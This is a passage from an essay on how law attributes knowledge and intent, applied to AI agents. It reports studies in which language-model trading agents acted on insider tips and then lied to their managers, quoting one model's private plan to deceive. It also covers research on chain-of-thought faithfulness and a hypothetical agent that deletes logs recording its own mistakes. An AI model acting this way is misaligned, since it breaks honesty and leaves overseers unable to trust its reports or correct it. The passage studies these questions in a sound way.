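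Awareness tests and information barriers both spare a court from examining the trader's reasons. An awareness test allows the trader to know the fact but not to trade while knowing it, whereas a barrier keeps the fact from the trader, so the fact cannot be the reason for a trade. A plan fixed in advance works like a barrier because the trader decides before learning the fact.

Engineers can apply both methods to AI agents. A language model acts on its context, the text available to it at the time, which includes its instructions, earlier steps and any documents it has opened. A deployer could forbid an agent to trade a company's shares while unpublished news about the company is in its context. Anyone with a full record of the run could check whether the agent complied. They would have to decide which documents counted as unpublished news, but not why the agent traded. The rule therefore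 replaces a requirement about reasons with a behaviour-only specification.

A fact on page 900 of a long file may be in an agent's context and still have no effect on what the agent does, so the Second Circuit's remark about the human brain may be wrong for a language model. An awareness test based on the context would then forbid some trades that the information did not influence. The deployer can measure how often this happens by running the agent with and without the document.

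A barrier suits the agent that deletes expired logs, since the deployer can show it the files' dates and withhold their contents. The agent then can't delete a log because of the mistake recorded in it, unless it has another source of that information. It might remember making the mistake a week earlier, guess from the file's size, or find out by searching the rest of the system if it has permission. The deployer could also have the agent list the files it will delete before it opens any of them, and investigate any later change to the list.

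Neither method works if the agent needs the forbidden information for a legitimate part of its task. An agent that diagnoses faults has to read error logs, including those that record its own errors. It will be aware of its mistakes whenever it recommends keeping or deleting a log, so an awareness test would forbid every such recommendation. A deployer who wants to prevent the agent's knowledge of its mistakes from influencing its recommendations has to examine its reasons.

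### A trading agent that hid its tip

In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, trade shares for a simulated firm. While under pressure to perform well, the agent received inside information about a merger. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the information anyway. It then consistently hid the real reason from its manager, though nobody had instructed it to deceive. The researchers also varied the agent's instructions, the pressure, the risk of being caught and whether it could reason privately before it acted.

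Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *When Agents Collude* with seven openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. In their version, the public recommendation is to hold the shares, but the private tip reveals that a merger is imminent. The agent decides whether to trade and reports its reasons to the manager, who then asks whether the agent knew about the merger beforehand. They used four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. They ran each combination 100 times for each model, both with one agent and with a team of three.

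| Result | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% of runs | 68.2% of runs |
| Hid the tip in its report | 90.8% of those that traded | 91.4% of those that traded |
| Kept hiding it when asked | 96.5% of those that hid it | 99.8% of those that hid it |
| Did all three | 31.0% of runs | 62.2% of runs |

The instructions made a difference, but they did not always prevent the trade. When the organisation was under threat, teams traded on the tip in 95.6 per cent of runs, and they deceived the manager to the end in 80 per cent of runs even with the ethical instructions. Part of the difference between teams and single agents may come from how the researchers divided the work. One member's job was to pass on relevant public and private information, and the member who made the decision could read everything the others had written, whereas a bank uses an information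 barrier to keep private information from the people who make trading decisions.

The seven models date from 2024 and 2025 and were well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to what the newer systems would do. It is also somewhat uncertain how many of the trades depended on the tip. Another language model classified each run from the trade, the report and the answer to the manager. This resembles the inference in *Adler*, since the agent had the tip and bought the shares. The public advice to hold strengthens the inference, but runs without the tip would test it directly.

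Onyame and colleagues also trained the models on general examples of honesty that did not involve insider trading. After this training, single agents traded on the tip in 24 per cent of runs and teams in 37 per cent. Among the teams that did trade, the share that deceived the manager to the end fell only from about 91 to 81 per cent. Teams therefore improved mostly by making fewer improper trades, and only slightly by admitting to them more often. In a second stage of training, a small model already trained for honesty guided the larger ones word by word as they wrote, and the share of all team runs that ended in sustained deception fell from 30 to 15 per cent.

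### Whether a chain of thought can serve as a confession

In one run, before answering the manager, a Llama model admitted in its private reasoning that it had made its decision "based on insider information from Sally", the colleague who had sent the tip. It then planned a deceptive reply and told the manager that its algorithms had identified the shares from market trends. The reply is a pretext like those the prosecutors gave for their jury strikes, and the private reasoning resembles Smith's voicemail. Investigators also read agents' reasoning for evidence of motive after a real intrusion in July 2026.

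A chain of thought is useful as a confession only if models usually write down what influenced them. Researchers call this property faithfulness and often test it with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning.

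Chen and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When training had rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it mentioned them in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models, so older kinds of model may be worse at this.

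In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models. He asked each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. How often the models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. When models followed an answer the user had suggested, they acknowledged it only 53.9 per cent of the time.

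Young also searched the text for words that referred to the hints. He found them in about 87.5 per cent of the private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, and suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. The difference gives investigators good reason to obtain the reasoning as well as the answer, but it is weaker evidence of suppression. A word search can count a passage that mentions a hint only to dismiss it, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

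The measured rates also depend on what counts as an admission, and researchers disagree about that. In a related study, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For answers suggested by the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

The less often an agent admits its real reasons, the less an investigator can learn from a chain of thought that doesn't mention a tip. Suppose that an agent is as likely as not to have acted on a tip, and that it never admits to a reason it didn't have. If it admits its real reasons 25 per cent of the time, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the tip lowers the probability that it acted on the tip only from 50 to 43 per cent. If it admits them 89.9 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 9 per cent. But the 89.9 per cent rate comes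 from multiple-choice questions on which the model had little to gain by hiding anything, so an investigator can't assume the same rate for an agent whose training rewarded it for hiding its reasons.

### Corroboration

American courts usually require other evidence to support a confession. In *Opper v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court considered the case of Opper, a contractor who wanted the Air Force to buy his goggles. An Air Force employee named Hollifield had argued for the goggles after an engineer rejected them. Opper told the FBI that he had later given Hollifield $1,000 and then another $200, but insisted that the money was a loan. Prosecutors needed his statements to prove the payment.

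The Court held that admissions a suspect makes after a crime need corroboration, because an overzealous investigator or the strain of being under suspicion can distort them. The same applies to statements that give an innocent explanation for the suspect's conduct, as Opper's did. The government must produce "substantial independent evidence which would tend to establish the trustworthiness of the statement", though this evidence need not prove the whole crime. Prosecutors had a record of a telephone call from Hollifield's home to Opper, a cheque for $1,000 and an airline ticket in Hollifield's name. The Court found this enough and upheld the conviction.

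The justices treated statements made before a crime differently, having held in an earlier case that such statements have none of these weaknesses. A chain of thought written before a trade looks like such a statement, since no investigator has questioned the agent and it may have no reason to expect questioning. But the distinction depends on how people behave under suspicion, and a model's reasoning can be unreliable for other reasons. The developer may have trained the model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, or the model may produce a plausible account that has little to do with how it reached its decision. An investigator should therefore look for corroboration whether the agent wrote the text before or after the trade.

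The cheque and the ticket in *Opper* confirmed that Opper had paid Hollifield, but they could not show whether the money was a bribe or a loan. The jury had to infer that from the rest of the evidence. Similarly, an agent's records can confirm that it opened the message with the tip and bought the shares two minutes later, without establishing that it bought them because of the tip.

An investigator can corroborate the reason by rerunning the agent without the tip and seeing whether it still buys the same number of shares at the same time. The investigator also needs to check the agent's innocent explanations. The Llama model gave its algorithms as the explanation, so the investigator can check whether it had run any analysis and what the result was.

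Once an employee of the firm reads the admission, they know about the tip, and any further trades they make in those shares fall under the awareness test. The first trade is harder to classify because Rule 10b5-1 refers to the "individual making the investment decision", and only the firm's software had read the tip at that point.

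## How the law attributes a state of mind to a corporation

A corporation can own property, sign contracts and commit crimes, but it has no mind of its own. If a trading firm's software reads a secret tip that no employee sees, a court needs a rule to decide whether the firm knew the secret. Courts needed such rules long before software could trade, because companies are often accused of offences that require knowledge or intent. LSJ, a magazine for Australian solicitors, gives the orthodox view that a corporation can think and act only through human beings, so its state of mind must be some person's. Judges and legislators have disagreed about which person's state of mind counts, and some have instead examined how the company runs.

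### The mind of a senior officer

In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords held that only the people who directed the company counted as the company itself. A Tesco supermarket had advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the reduced packs ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with full-price ones, and the store manager failed to notice. A customer had to pay the full price, and an inspector prosecuted Tesco. The company had a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords held that the store manager was another person, since he was one of hundreds of managers who followed a system of supervision that head office had set up.

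The offence required no mental state, so the judges were deciding whose carelessness counted as Tesco's. English courts have used the same test for knowledge and intent. Bant (2022), in *Catching the Corporate Conscience*, lists the people who might qualify under it: the board, the managing director and perhaps a few senior officers, agents and delegates.

Six weeks after the Tesco decision, Mr Fletcher-Cooke, an MP, complained in Parliament that nobody had imagined a large concern could escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the Act. In *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, Bant and Faugno (2024) side with the MP. They think the rule works for small family firms but fails for large companies, where the relevant knowledge is spread among many people and directors can truthfully say they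 did not know what was going on.

Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company now commits fraud or bribery, for example, if a senior manager does so while acting within their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to run them. This probably includes the head of a large division but not the manager of one supermarket among hundreds. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included a clause extending the rule to all offences.

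The 2023 Act also made it an offence for a large company to fail to prevent fraud. The company is guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors do not have to show that the company knew about the fraud. Bant and Faugno worry that such offences treat companies as merely careless, when a lack of precautions may be evidence of what they wanted.

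### The mind of any employee

American federal courts use a much broader rule. Managers at the New York Central railroad gave sugar refiners secret rebates on the published price of carrying sugar to Detroit. A federal statute banned the rebates and treated the act of an employee within the scope of his job as the company's act. The railroad argued that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the railroad's conviction. Under the rule that developed from this case, a company has the intent of any employee who commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had forbidden the conduct.

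Bant and Faugno point out that under this rule, a well-run company can be guilty because of one bad employee, while a company with a long history of misconduct can escape liability if no single employee had the required state of mind. Many Australian statutes have the second weakness too, because they treat the company as having the state of mind of whichever employee or agent engaged in the misconduct.

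### Knowledge pooled across employees

In the 1980s a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by giving one teller several cheques for less than $10,000 each. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above that amount, but the bank did not report these. The trial judge told jurors to add up what the employees knew, so that if one knew part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide their work, and the knowledge needed for it, among their staff.

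The obvious objection to combining employees' knowledge is that the corporation can end up with a guilty mind that no person had. Suppose a teller sees the cheques without knowing the rule, and the compliance officer who knows the rule never hears about the cheques. Neither has knowingly done anything wrong, and their failure to talk looks like negligence, but combining their knowledge turns it into a knowing violation.

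One reply is that the bank decides which employees learn what, so keeping the two facts apart should not leave it better off than a sole trader who knew both. That justifies making the bank responsible, but not necessarily for a crime of knowledge. Another reply is that the court pooled only knowledge. The offence also required wilfulness, which the jury had to find separately, for instance from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duty to report. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a different appeals court refused to go further, holding that pieces of innocent knowledge held by several employees do not amount to a knowing fraud on the government.

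Pooling would also defeat the information barriers that banks use to prevent insider trading, because whatever the merger advisers knew would count against the traders.

### Corporate culture

Part 2.5 of the Australian Criminal Code lets prosecutors prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that it authorised or permitted the offence. One way to show this is to prove that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance". Another is to prove that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company, or in the part of it where the offence took place.

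The drafters drew on the American scholar Pamela Bucy, who argued that a company has an ethos separate from the values of the people in it and should be found guilty only if that ethos encouraged the crime. *The Body Corporate* (Diamantis, 2020) contrasts her approach with William Laufer's, which would compare the company with average corporations acting in similar ways. Laufer's test is closer to an objective standard.

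No court has decided a case on the culture provisions, though they are about thirty years old. Bant and Faugno describe the only prosecution to go to trial on them, *R v Potter* (2015), which the judge dismissed before it reached the jury. The offence required dishonesty, which the provisions do not mention. More generally, a lax culture might accompany intending an offence, knowing about it or not caring, and the Code gives no test for telling which. The Law Commission left corporate culture out of the reform options it gave the British government in 2022.

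Inquiries into Australian casinos provide two examples of how the evidence might be gathered. Consultants for Crown, a casino company, surveyed its staff and interviewed managers about their experience of the company. An independent expert examined the policies and practices of the departments responsible for particular kinds of misconduct. Bant and Faugno find the second approach more promising for the law because it produces evidence that others can check.

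### Reading purpose from the system

Elise Bant, a law professor in Australia, has developed this idea into a theory she calls systems intentionality. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) explains that a company has no memory or intuition, so it can pursue its purposes only through systems of conduct. These include written procedures, pay schemes, software and unwritten habits. A court can therefore establish what the company intended by examining how its systems work in practice.

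On this argument, the company intended at least the conduct that its system produces, because a system coordinates many actions and such coordination rarely happens by accident. Whether the company also intended the results depends on the features of the system. The company must know the main features, or it could not keep operating the system. If it claims that the outcome was a mistake, it has to explain how the mistake arose. The court looks at the whole system over time, including steps that the company left out and how it responded when things went wrong.

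Bant's usual example is a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. If this happens once, the food processor may have broken. If the cook leaves out the same steps every week, the natural conclusion is that the cook wants pancakes, regardless of whether a helper or a machine beat the eggs, or what the helper was thinking.

The first major test of the theory was *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), in the High Court of Australia. Captain Cook College sold vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. It used recruiters who earned commission, and knew that some of them signed up people who did not understand the loan or could not do the course. As safeguards, the college phoned new students itself and withdrew those who had not engaged with the course by the date their fees became payable. About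 half of the students dropped out before that date.

The college then removed both safeguards after recruiters complained that they were losing money, and its profits rose from $326,000 to $18.9 million, according to Melbourne Law School's *Corporate wrongdoers more likely to face justice*. Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct* reports that the regulator's claim concerned about $54 million in revenue from unwitting or unsuitable students. All seven judges upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably, which is a civil wrong under Australian consumer law.

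Justice Gordon adopted Bant's approach, writing that corporations "'think' and act through systems". The college had created the safeguards because it knew the risk, so removing them showed that it intended to profit at the students' expense. Justice Edelman reached a similar conclusion by separating means from ends. The college chose to enrol unsuitable students as a means of increasing its profits, even if it did not want them for their own sake. In the terms used for murder, the college directly intended to enrol them and did not just foresee their enrolment as a side effect.

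Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, says Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported Gordon's reasoning, while Bant says only that they arguably did. Neither Cheong nor Bant lists the other three judges as supporters. The case was also civil, so it did not settle whether prosecutors can prove a criminal state of mind in this way.

Other Australian cases show how much depends on the evidence. Empower, a training company, gave its recruiters no written instructions to mislead anyone. But it paid them by commission, funded the free laptops they used to attract students, and gave them no training in consumer law. The judge found "callous indifference", which is closer to recklessness than to purpose. Another college tracked how many students each recruiter brought in and dropped those who missed a monthly minimum, but did not supervise how they recruited.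 Removing a working safeguard is better evidence of purpose than never having had one, because the company has seen what the safeguard prevents.

One weakness of Bant's theory is that the purpose a court finds can depend on how much of the company it counts as part of "the system". Ending the phone calls, considered alone, might have been a way to save staff time. It looks predatory only when the court also considers the recruiters' commissions and the date on which fees fell due. Bant says in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* that the college's decision "had only one aim", but a lawyer for the college could have suggested others. She would reply that the court should look at everything relevant to the legal question and let the company prove an innocent explanation.

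That reply puts what Bant and Faugno describe as an evidential burden on the company, which must produce some evidence of a mistake. If jurors in a criminal trial could think the company had to disprove intent, American courts would probably object, as the Supreme Court did in *Sandstrom* and *Francis*.

Companies also keep bad practices because nobody has looked at them. Bant gives the example of a retailer that sells very cheap clothes from a country known for forced labour and never investigates its suppliers. She regards this as a conscious choice not to inquire. Her view is persuasive if someone at the retailer raised the question and chose not to pursue it, but otherwise it treats negligence as wilful blindness.

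### One company under each rule

Suppose it is an offence to knowingly charge for financial advice that nobody will give. A company charges its customers a monthly advice fee. Its bereavement staff record deaths but cannot see the fees. Billing staff check the list of charges each month but cannot see who has died. The billing program charges every customer until someone cancels the fee, and nothing links it to the record of deaths. Complaints staff refund any disputed fee without asking why. The company has charged dead customers for three years, but no employee has compared the two records.

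In another version, the program stops the fee automatically when a customer dies. A billing clerk who is short of his revenue target restarts the fee on one dead man's account, against written orders. The table shows whether the company knowingly charged a dead customer in each version.

| Rule | No employee connects the records | A clerk restarts the fee against orders |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officer or senior manager | No | No |
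| Any employee | No | Yes |
| Pooled knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Corporate culture | Arguable | No |
| Systems intentionality | Probably | No |

Under the any-employee rule, the company that tried to prevent the offence is guilty and the company that committed it every month is not. If employees' knowledge is pooled, both are guilty. Systems intentionality gives the result most people would want, which is that only the second company is guilty. The unlinked records were part of that company's system, whereas the clerk departed from the first company's system.

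The company must know that its program charges everyone until someone cancels, and that some customers die, but it does not follow that it knew a particular customer was dead when it charged him. The Law Commission raised a similar doubt about whether the theory could establish the specific knowledge that most offences require. Pooled knowledge does cover the particular customer, but only by combining two facts that nobody had combined.

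### What carries over to AI agents

Bant's theory covers automated systems, but it treats them as the company's tools. She says code has no autonomy in making decisions, so a court should read a program's settings as evidence of what the company wanted. Her theory concerns only the company that runs the AI system, though some scholars would extend these doctrines to the system's own intentions.

The method carries over well to that company. Suppose the deployer of the log-deleting agent at first required an employee to approve the deletion of any error log, and employees refused half of the requests. The deployer then dropped the approval step, kept paying its operations team a bonus for low error counts, and left the agent running after an audit found that error logs were disappearing. Nobody told the agent to hide anything, but the deployer removed a working safeguard and accepted the result,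 much as the college did. Its records of past settings would show when it made each change and what it knew by then.

Those facts would not establish why the agent deleted a log. The agent might delete every expired file, whether or not it records errors, while its deployer is glad that the records of errors are gone. An investigator can also look for evidence of a plan in the agent's own work, such as a script that searches for the agent's errors and that the agent saves and reuses in later tasks. But if the tendency to delete logs comes from training, the agent cannot decide to keep or correct it between runs. The developer and deployer make that decision, so if the tendency persists, that is evidence of their purpose and not the agent's.

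Training also produces tendencies that nobody designed or approved. Edelman described systems "built with the authority of senior persons controlling the company", which would cover the decision to deploy the agent but perhaps not a tendency that training produced. Gordon accepted that a system can develop "organically as a practice". Her description suits AI agents better, provided someone at the company has had a chance to notice the tendency.

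Bant says that a court construes a company's state of mind from its systems rather than inferring it, because the company has no natural mind behind them. An AI agent also differs from a company in that engineers can examine the processing that led to its action. They can rerun the agent with one detail changed or study its internal workings, and the results may contradict the purpose that its design suggests. They should therefore treat the design as evidence of the agent's reasons, but not as conclusive evidence.

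When a deployer splits a task among several agents, pooling their knowledge can misrepresent why the system acted. One agent may read that a log records a mistake, while another, which never sees this, deletes the log because it has expired. Combining what they know would make it look as if the system knowingly deleted evidence of a mistake, although the mistake had no influence on the deletion. But if the first agent also chose which files to pass to the second, an investigator would have to rerun both together to see whether the mistake affected that choice.

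The law's rules for companies also rely on people whom a court can question and punish. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* describes how the regulator sought penalties against the college's acting chief executive, Mr Wills. The High Court upheld the finding that he was knowingly involved. A witness like Wills can describe meetings that left no record, and he risks prosecution for lying under oath. An AI agent questioned months later may have no record of the run, and it has no comparable reason to fear being caught in a lie.

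Deterrence helps to justify even the crude any-employee rule. A railroad that may be fined for its managers' rebates, whether or not its directors knew of them, has a reason to supervise those managers. An AI agent has no money or career to lose, so liability creates the same incentive only if it falls on the developer or deployer. An engineer checking the agent's reasons usually wants to predict what it will do next, and a rule designed to decide who should pay for past harm may be a poor way to do that.

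## Experiments on how people judge mental states

Every legal method described so far depends on a person deciding what someone else knew or wanted. Courts seldom learn whether those decisions were right. Researchers can check such decisions by inventing a story in which they set the character's state of mind, then asking people to identify it. Since the early 1990s they have run these experiments with students, members of the public and professional judges, and more recently they have used stories about robots.

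### Sorting the four levels of culpability

The early results conflicted. In 1992 Severance, Goodman and Loftus gave 46 American students stories in which one person harmed another with intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. The students could reliably separate only the two extremes, intent and negligence, and reading the legal definitions did not help. At about the same time, Robinson and Darley found that people punished knowing harm more than reckless harm, and reckless harm more than negligent harm, which matches the *Model Penal Code*'s ranking of these mental states. But Robinson and Darley's participants read all the versions of each story together, which made the differences very easy to notice, whereas a juror hears about only one defendant in one state of mind.

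In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. They wrote 30 stories about a man named John, each with five versions. In one story, he drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each story had three sentences, and only the middle one changed between versions, to show whether John acted with purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence or no fault at all. Nobody read the same story twice. Across all the experiments, 1,326 American adults took part online.

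In the sorting experiment, 201 people each read 30 stories and matched John's state of mind in each story to one of five definitions, which they could consult throughout. Other groups rated from 0 to 9 how much John deserved to be punished. The punishment ratings in the table come from a later experiment with the same stories and slightly clearer definitions.

| John's state of mind | Typical wording in the story | Sorted correctly | Average punishment |
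|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants to cause the harm | 78% | 5.7 |
| Knowledge | Practically certain that the harm will occur | 50% | 4.9 |
| Recklessness | Aware of a substantial risk but ignores it | 40% | 4.8 |
| Negligence | Wasn't paying attention | 48% | 3.4 |
| No fault | As careful as he could be | 88% | 1.4 |

Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, so these people understood something about every category. They recognised deliberate harm and pure accident well, but misread the reckless stories more than half the time. Nine professors of criminal law sorted the stories with 84 per cent accuracy, so the task was possible, but each professor read all 150 versions and could compare them.

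People also had trouble separating knowing from reckless harm when they rated punishment. Without definitions, the difference in punishment between the two was statistically significant in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those people punished recklessness more. Giving them the definitions did not change this, and neither did practice, since even people who sorted at least three-quarters of the stories correctly punished the two about equally.

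In Colorado, a knowing killing can bring up to 48 years in prison, while a reckless one may bring only probation.

### How far better wording helps

The wording of the definitions or the stories might have caused some of the confusion. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, tested this with another 1,613 people. Under the original definition, a reckless person "consciously disregards" a risk, which might suggest that a knowing person does not. Ginther and colleagues removed the phrase and simplified the definition of negligence. Correct sorting rose from 40 to 47 per cent for recklessness and from 48 to 63 per cent for negligence, but fell from 88 to 78 per cent for blameless conduct. They also recruited people through a different website, so the new definitions may not explain all of the change.

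Rewording the stories made more difference. When John went ahead despite realising that harm was "very likely", 42 per cent of people called him reckless, compared with 70 per cent when he realised that there was "some risk". Across all five reworded phrases, an average of 59 per cent of people correctly identified recklessness, and most of the others mistook it for knowledge.

Part of this gain came from Ginther and colleagues making the reckless stories less like the knowing ones by lowering the probability of harm. They argued that the Code does not require a high probability. Though that is a fair reading, jurors are more likely to need help when the harm was very likely but not certain. These participants had the most trouble with a distinction close to the one that decided Woollin's appeal, between "virtual certainty" and "substantial risk". Jurors who can't tell the two apart might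 return the same verdict under either direction.

Better sorting did not change the punishment ratings. Ginther and colleagues conclude that people can see some difference between knowing and reckless harm but don't think it matters much morally. *Decoding Guilty Minds*, a later article, reports that people eligible for jury service can apply the Code's four levels largely as it assumes, with little or no training. But the same people tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where the law usually requires knowledge. The 2014 experiments covered only the results of an act, such as an injury, and people may find it easier to apply the levels to facts, such as whether a suitcase contains drugs.

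People also find intent where the risk was low. In a 2012 study by Mueller, Solan and Darley, which Ginther and colleagues describe, an employer sent a worker to do an emergency repair and the worker was electrocuted. The researchers varied how likely the employer thought electrocution was. At a perceived risk of 3 per cent, 35 per cent of participants still said the employer had acted intentionally. The employer may have been reckless, but injuring the worker was not his purpose.

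Real jurors have a harder task than any of these participants. Shen and Ginther told people what John was thinking, in words chosen to match a legal category, while a juror has to work it out from conduct and from lawyers who disagree. But jurors also discuss the case with each other and hear far more of the facts, which may correct some mistakes. The error rates from these experiments therefore can't be applied to trials, but the experiments show that a person can know what John was thinking and still put it in the wrong category.

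### Bad side effects and good ones

In 2003 Joshua Knobe, an American philosopher, published an experiment about a company chairman. An adviser tells the chairman that a new business strategy will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and approves the strategy, and both predictions come true. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. In a second version, the strategy helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent. Most people say he did not help it intentionally. Other researchers have since found this difference, called the side-effect effect or Knobe effect, in several cultures and age groups. People are also more likely to say that someone knew about or wanted a side effect if it was bad.

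The chairman wanted only profit in both versions. Under the Code's narrow definition of intention, he intended neither the harm nor the help. Under tort law's broader definition, he intended both if he believed his adviser. Most people say that he caused the harm intentionally but not the help, which is inconsistent with both definitions.

Professional judges also showed this inconsistency. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects* (2017), gave both versions to 36 judges in France, where lay juries are rare. The judges had almost 17 years of experience on average, and two-thirds listed criminal law as a speciality. In yes-or-no answers, 86 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 11 per cent said that he helped it intentionally. Although the judges read both versions, 78 per cent gave different answers to the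 two. Their first answers alone showed a difference at least as large as the one Knobe had found among lay people.

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Some, including Knobe, argue that the ordinary concept of intentional action has a moral element, so people are using it correctly and the law has defined it too narrowly. Another defence is that going ahead despite a known harm reveals something about a person, because most people would hesitate, whereas accepting a free benefit does not. The psychologist Mark Alicke suggests that people first want to blame someone and then exaggerate how much control that person had.

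Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde tried to decide between these views by comparing a minor harm with a serious one. They asked 32 other French judges about a mayor who builds a road to speed up traffic and says he doesn't care about the environment. Some judges read that the work would temporarily disturb the animals there, and others read that it would kill them. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the mayor harmed the environment intentionally averaged 3.3 for the minor harm and 5.2 for the serious one. The mayor broke the same norm in both versions, so a broken norm can't explain the gap. They also point out that it would be odd if the law let the value of a vase decide whether someone broke it intentionally.

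However, the question put to these judges combined whether the mayor harmed the environment with whether the mayor did so intentionally. If the animals recover and everything goes back to normal, a judge might doubt that there was any harm, so the lower rating may partly reflect that doubt and not doubt about the intention. Both samples were small, and only about a third of the judges invited took part. Also, nobody asked the judges to answer as they would in court, where they might use a stricter definition.

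Later work gives more reason for caution about severity. In five experiments with 1,446 people, Strohmaier and Kneer's *Are Bad People More Culpable?* found that severity had limited and inconsistent effects. The character of the person who caused the harm mattered much more. Participants thought that a morally bad company director had acted more intentionally, more knowingly and more recklessly than a good one who caused the same harmful side effect, and so did legal professionals.

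The outcome has a stronger effect on blame and punishment. Kupfer and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier studies in which people punished the same reckless act more harshly when it happened to cause severe harm. In one of them, by Kneer and Machery, people inferred from a worse outcome that the person had been more careless, and they also punished him more than his apparent carelessness explained. The inference is the more serious problem for anyone trying to establish a mental state, because it lets the outcome change the finding about what the person was thinking. A court can openly decide to punish a fatal mistake more than a harmless one, but it can't properly treat a death as evidence that a driver paid less attention than another driver who did exactly the same thing and killed no one.

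### Brain scans of knowledge and recklessness

If people confuse knowledge with recklessness, a machine that measured the difference would be useful to a court. Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, looked for such a measure using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow.

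The researchers scanned 40 people playing a game about carrying a suitcase through a checkpoint. In each round, the participant saw between one and five suitcases, only one of which held valuable contents, and decided whether to carry one picked at random. The researchers treated rounds with one suitcase as knowledge, because the participant knew what he would be carrying. They treated rounds with more than one as recklessness, because he was aware only of a chance, such as one in five when there were five suitcases. They also varied the chance of being searched from zero to 80 per cent, and told half of the participants this chance before they saw the suitcases and half afterwards.

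The researchers then trained a statistical model to tell from a scan whether the participant had seen one suitcase or five. On scans it had not been trained on, the model was right 71 per cent of the time for the 20 people who learned the search risk first, in rounds where they agreed to carry the suitcase. Chance would very rarely produce a result that good. The model's accuracy in predicting the state of mind depended strongly on how much participants already knew about the risks when the suitcases appeared.

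This is good evidence that knowing and being unsure can differ in the brain, but it would not let a court determine what a defendant knew when she acted. The researchers scanned people at the moment of decision. A defendant would be scanned months after the act, if at all, and by then her brain activity reflects what she knows and feels about the trial. Training the model also required scans labelled with the right answer. The researchers could label theirs because they had chosen how many suitcases to display, but nobody has labelled scans from the time of a crime.

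The main comparison was also an easy one, between certainty and a 20 per cent chance, whereas a jury may have to distinguish practical certainty from strong suspicion. The participants were playing a game rather than actually smuggling. The instructions avoided the word "contraband" so as not to put off people who disliked breaking the law, and such people might think quite differently about real drugs. Even within the game, the model was wrong more than a quarter of the time, which is far too often for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

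An engineer could train a similar model on an AI agent's internal activity. Unlike a court, she would have labels, because she can stage the situations herself. But if she wants to detect whether the agent "knows" that a log records its own mistake, her labels will show only what was in the files it read, not whether the agent noticed it. Her detector may also fail outside the staged situations, just as a model trained on a game about suitcases may fail at a real border.

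### Do people think a robot can have a guilty mind?

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 people about an agent that knowingly risked causing substantial harm. The scenario varied in whether the agent was a human, a group acting as a single agent, or an AI-controlled robot, and in whether the harm occurred. Participants judged whether the action was wrong, how much blame the agent deserved, and whether it had been reckless or had wanted to inflict harm.

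Participants gave the three kinds of agent similar ratings for both blame and mental states. They seemed to mean this literally, unlike people who say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. When Stuart and Kneer let them say that the robot had "known" something only in a metaphorical sense, they were unwilling to do so.

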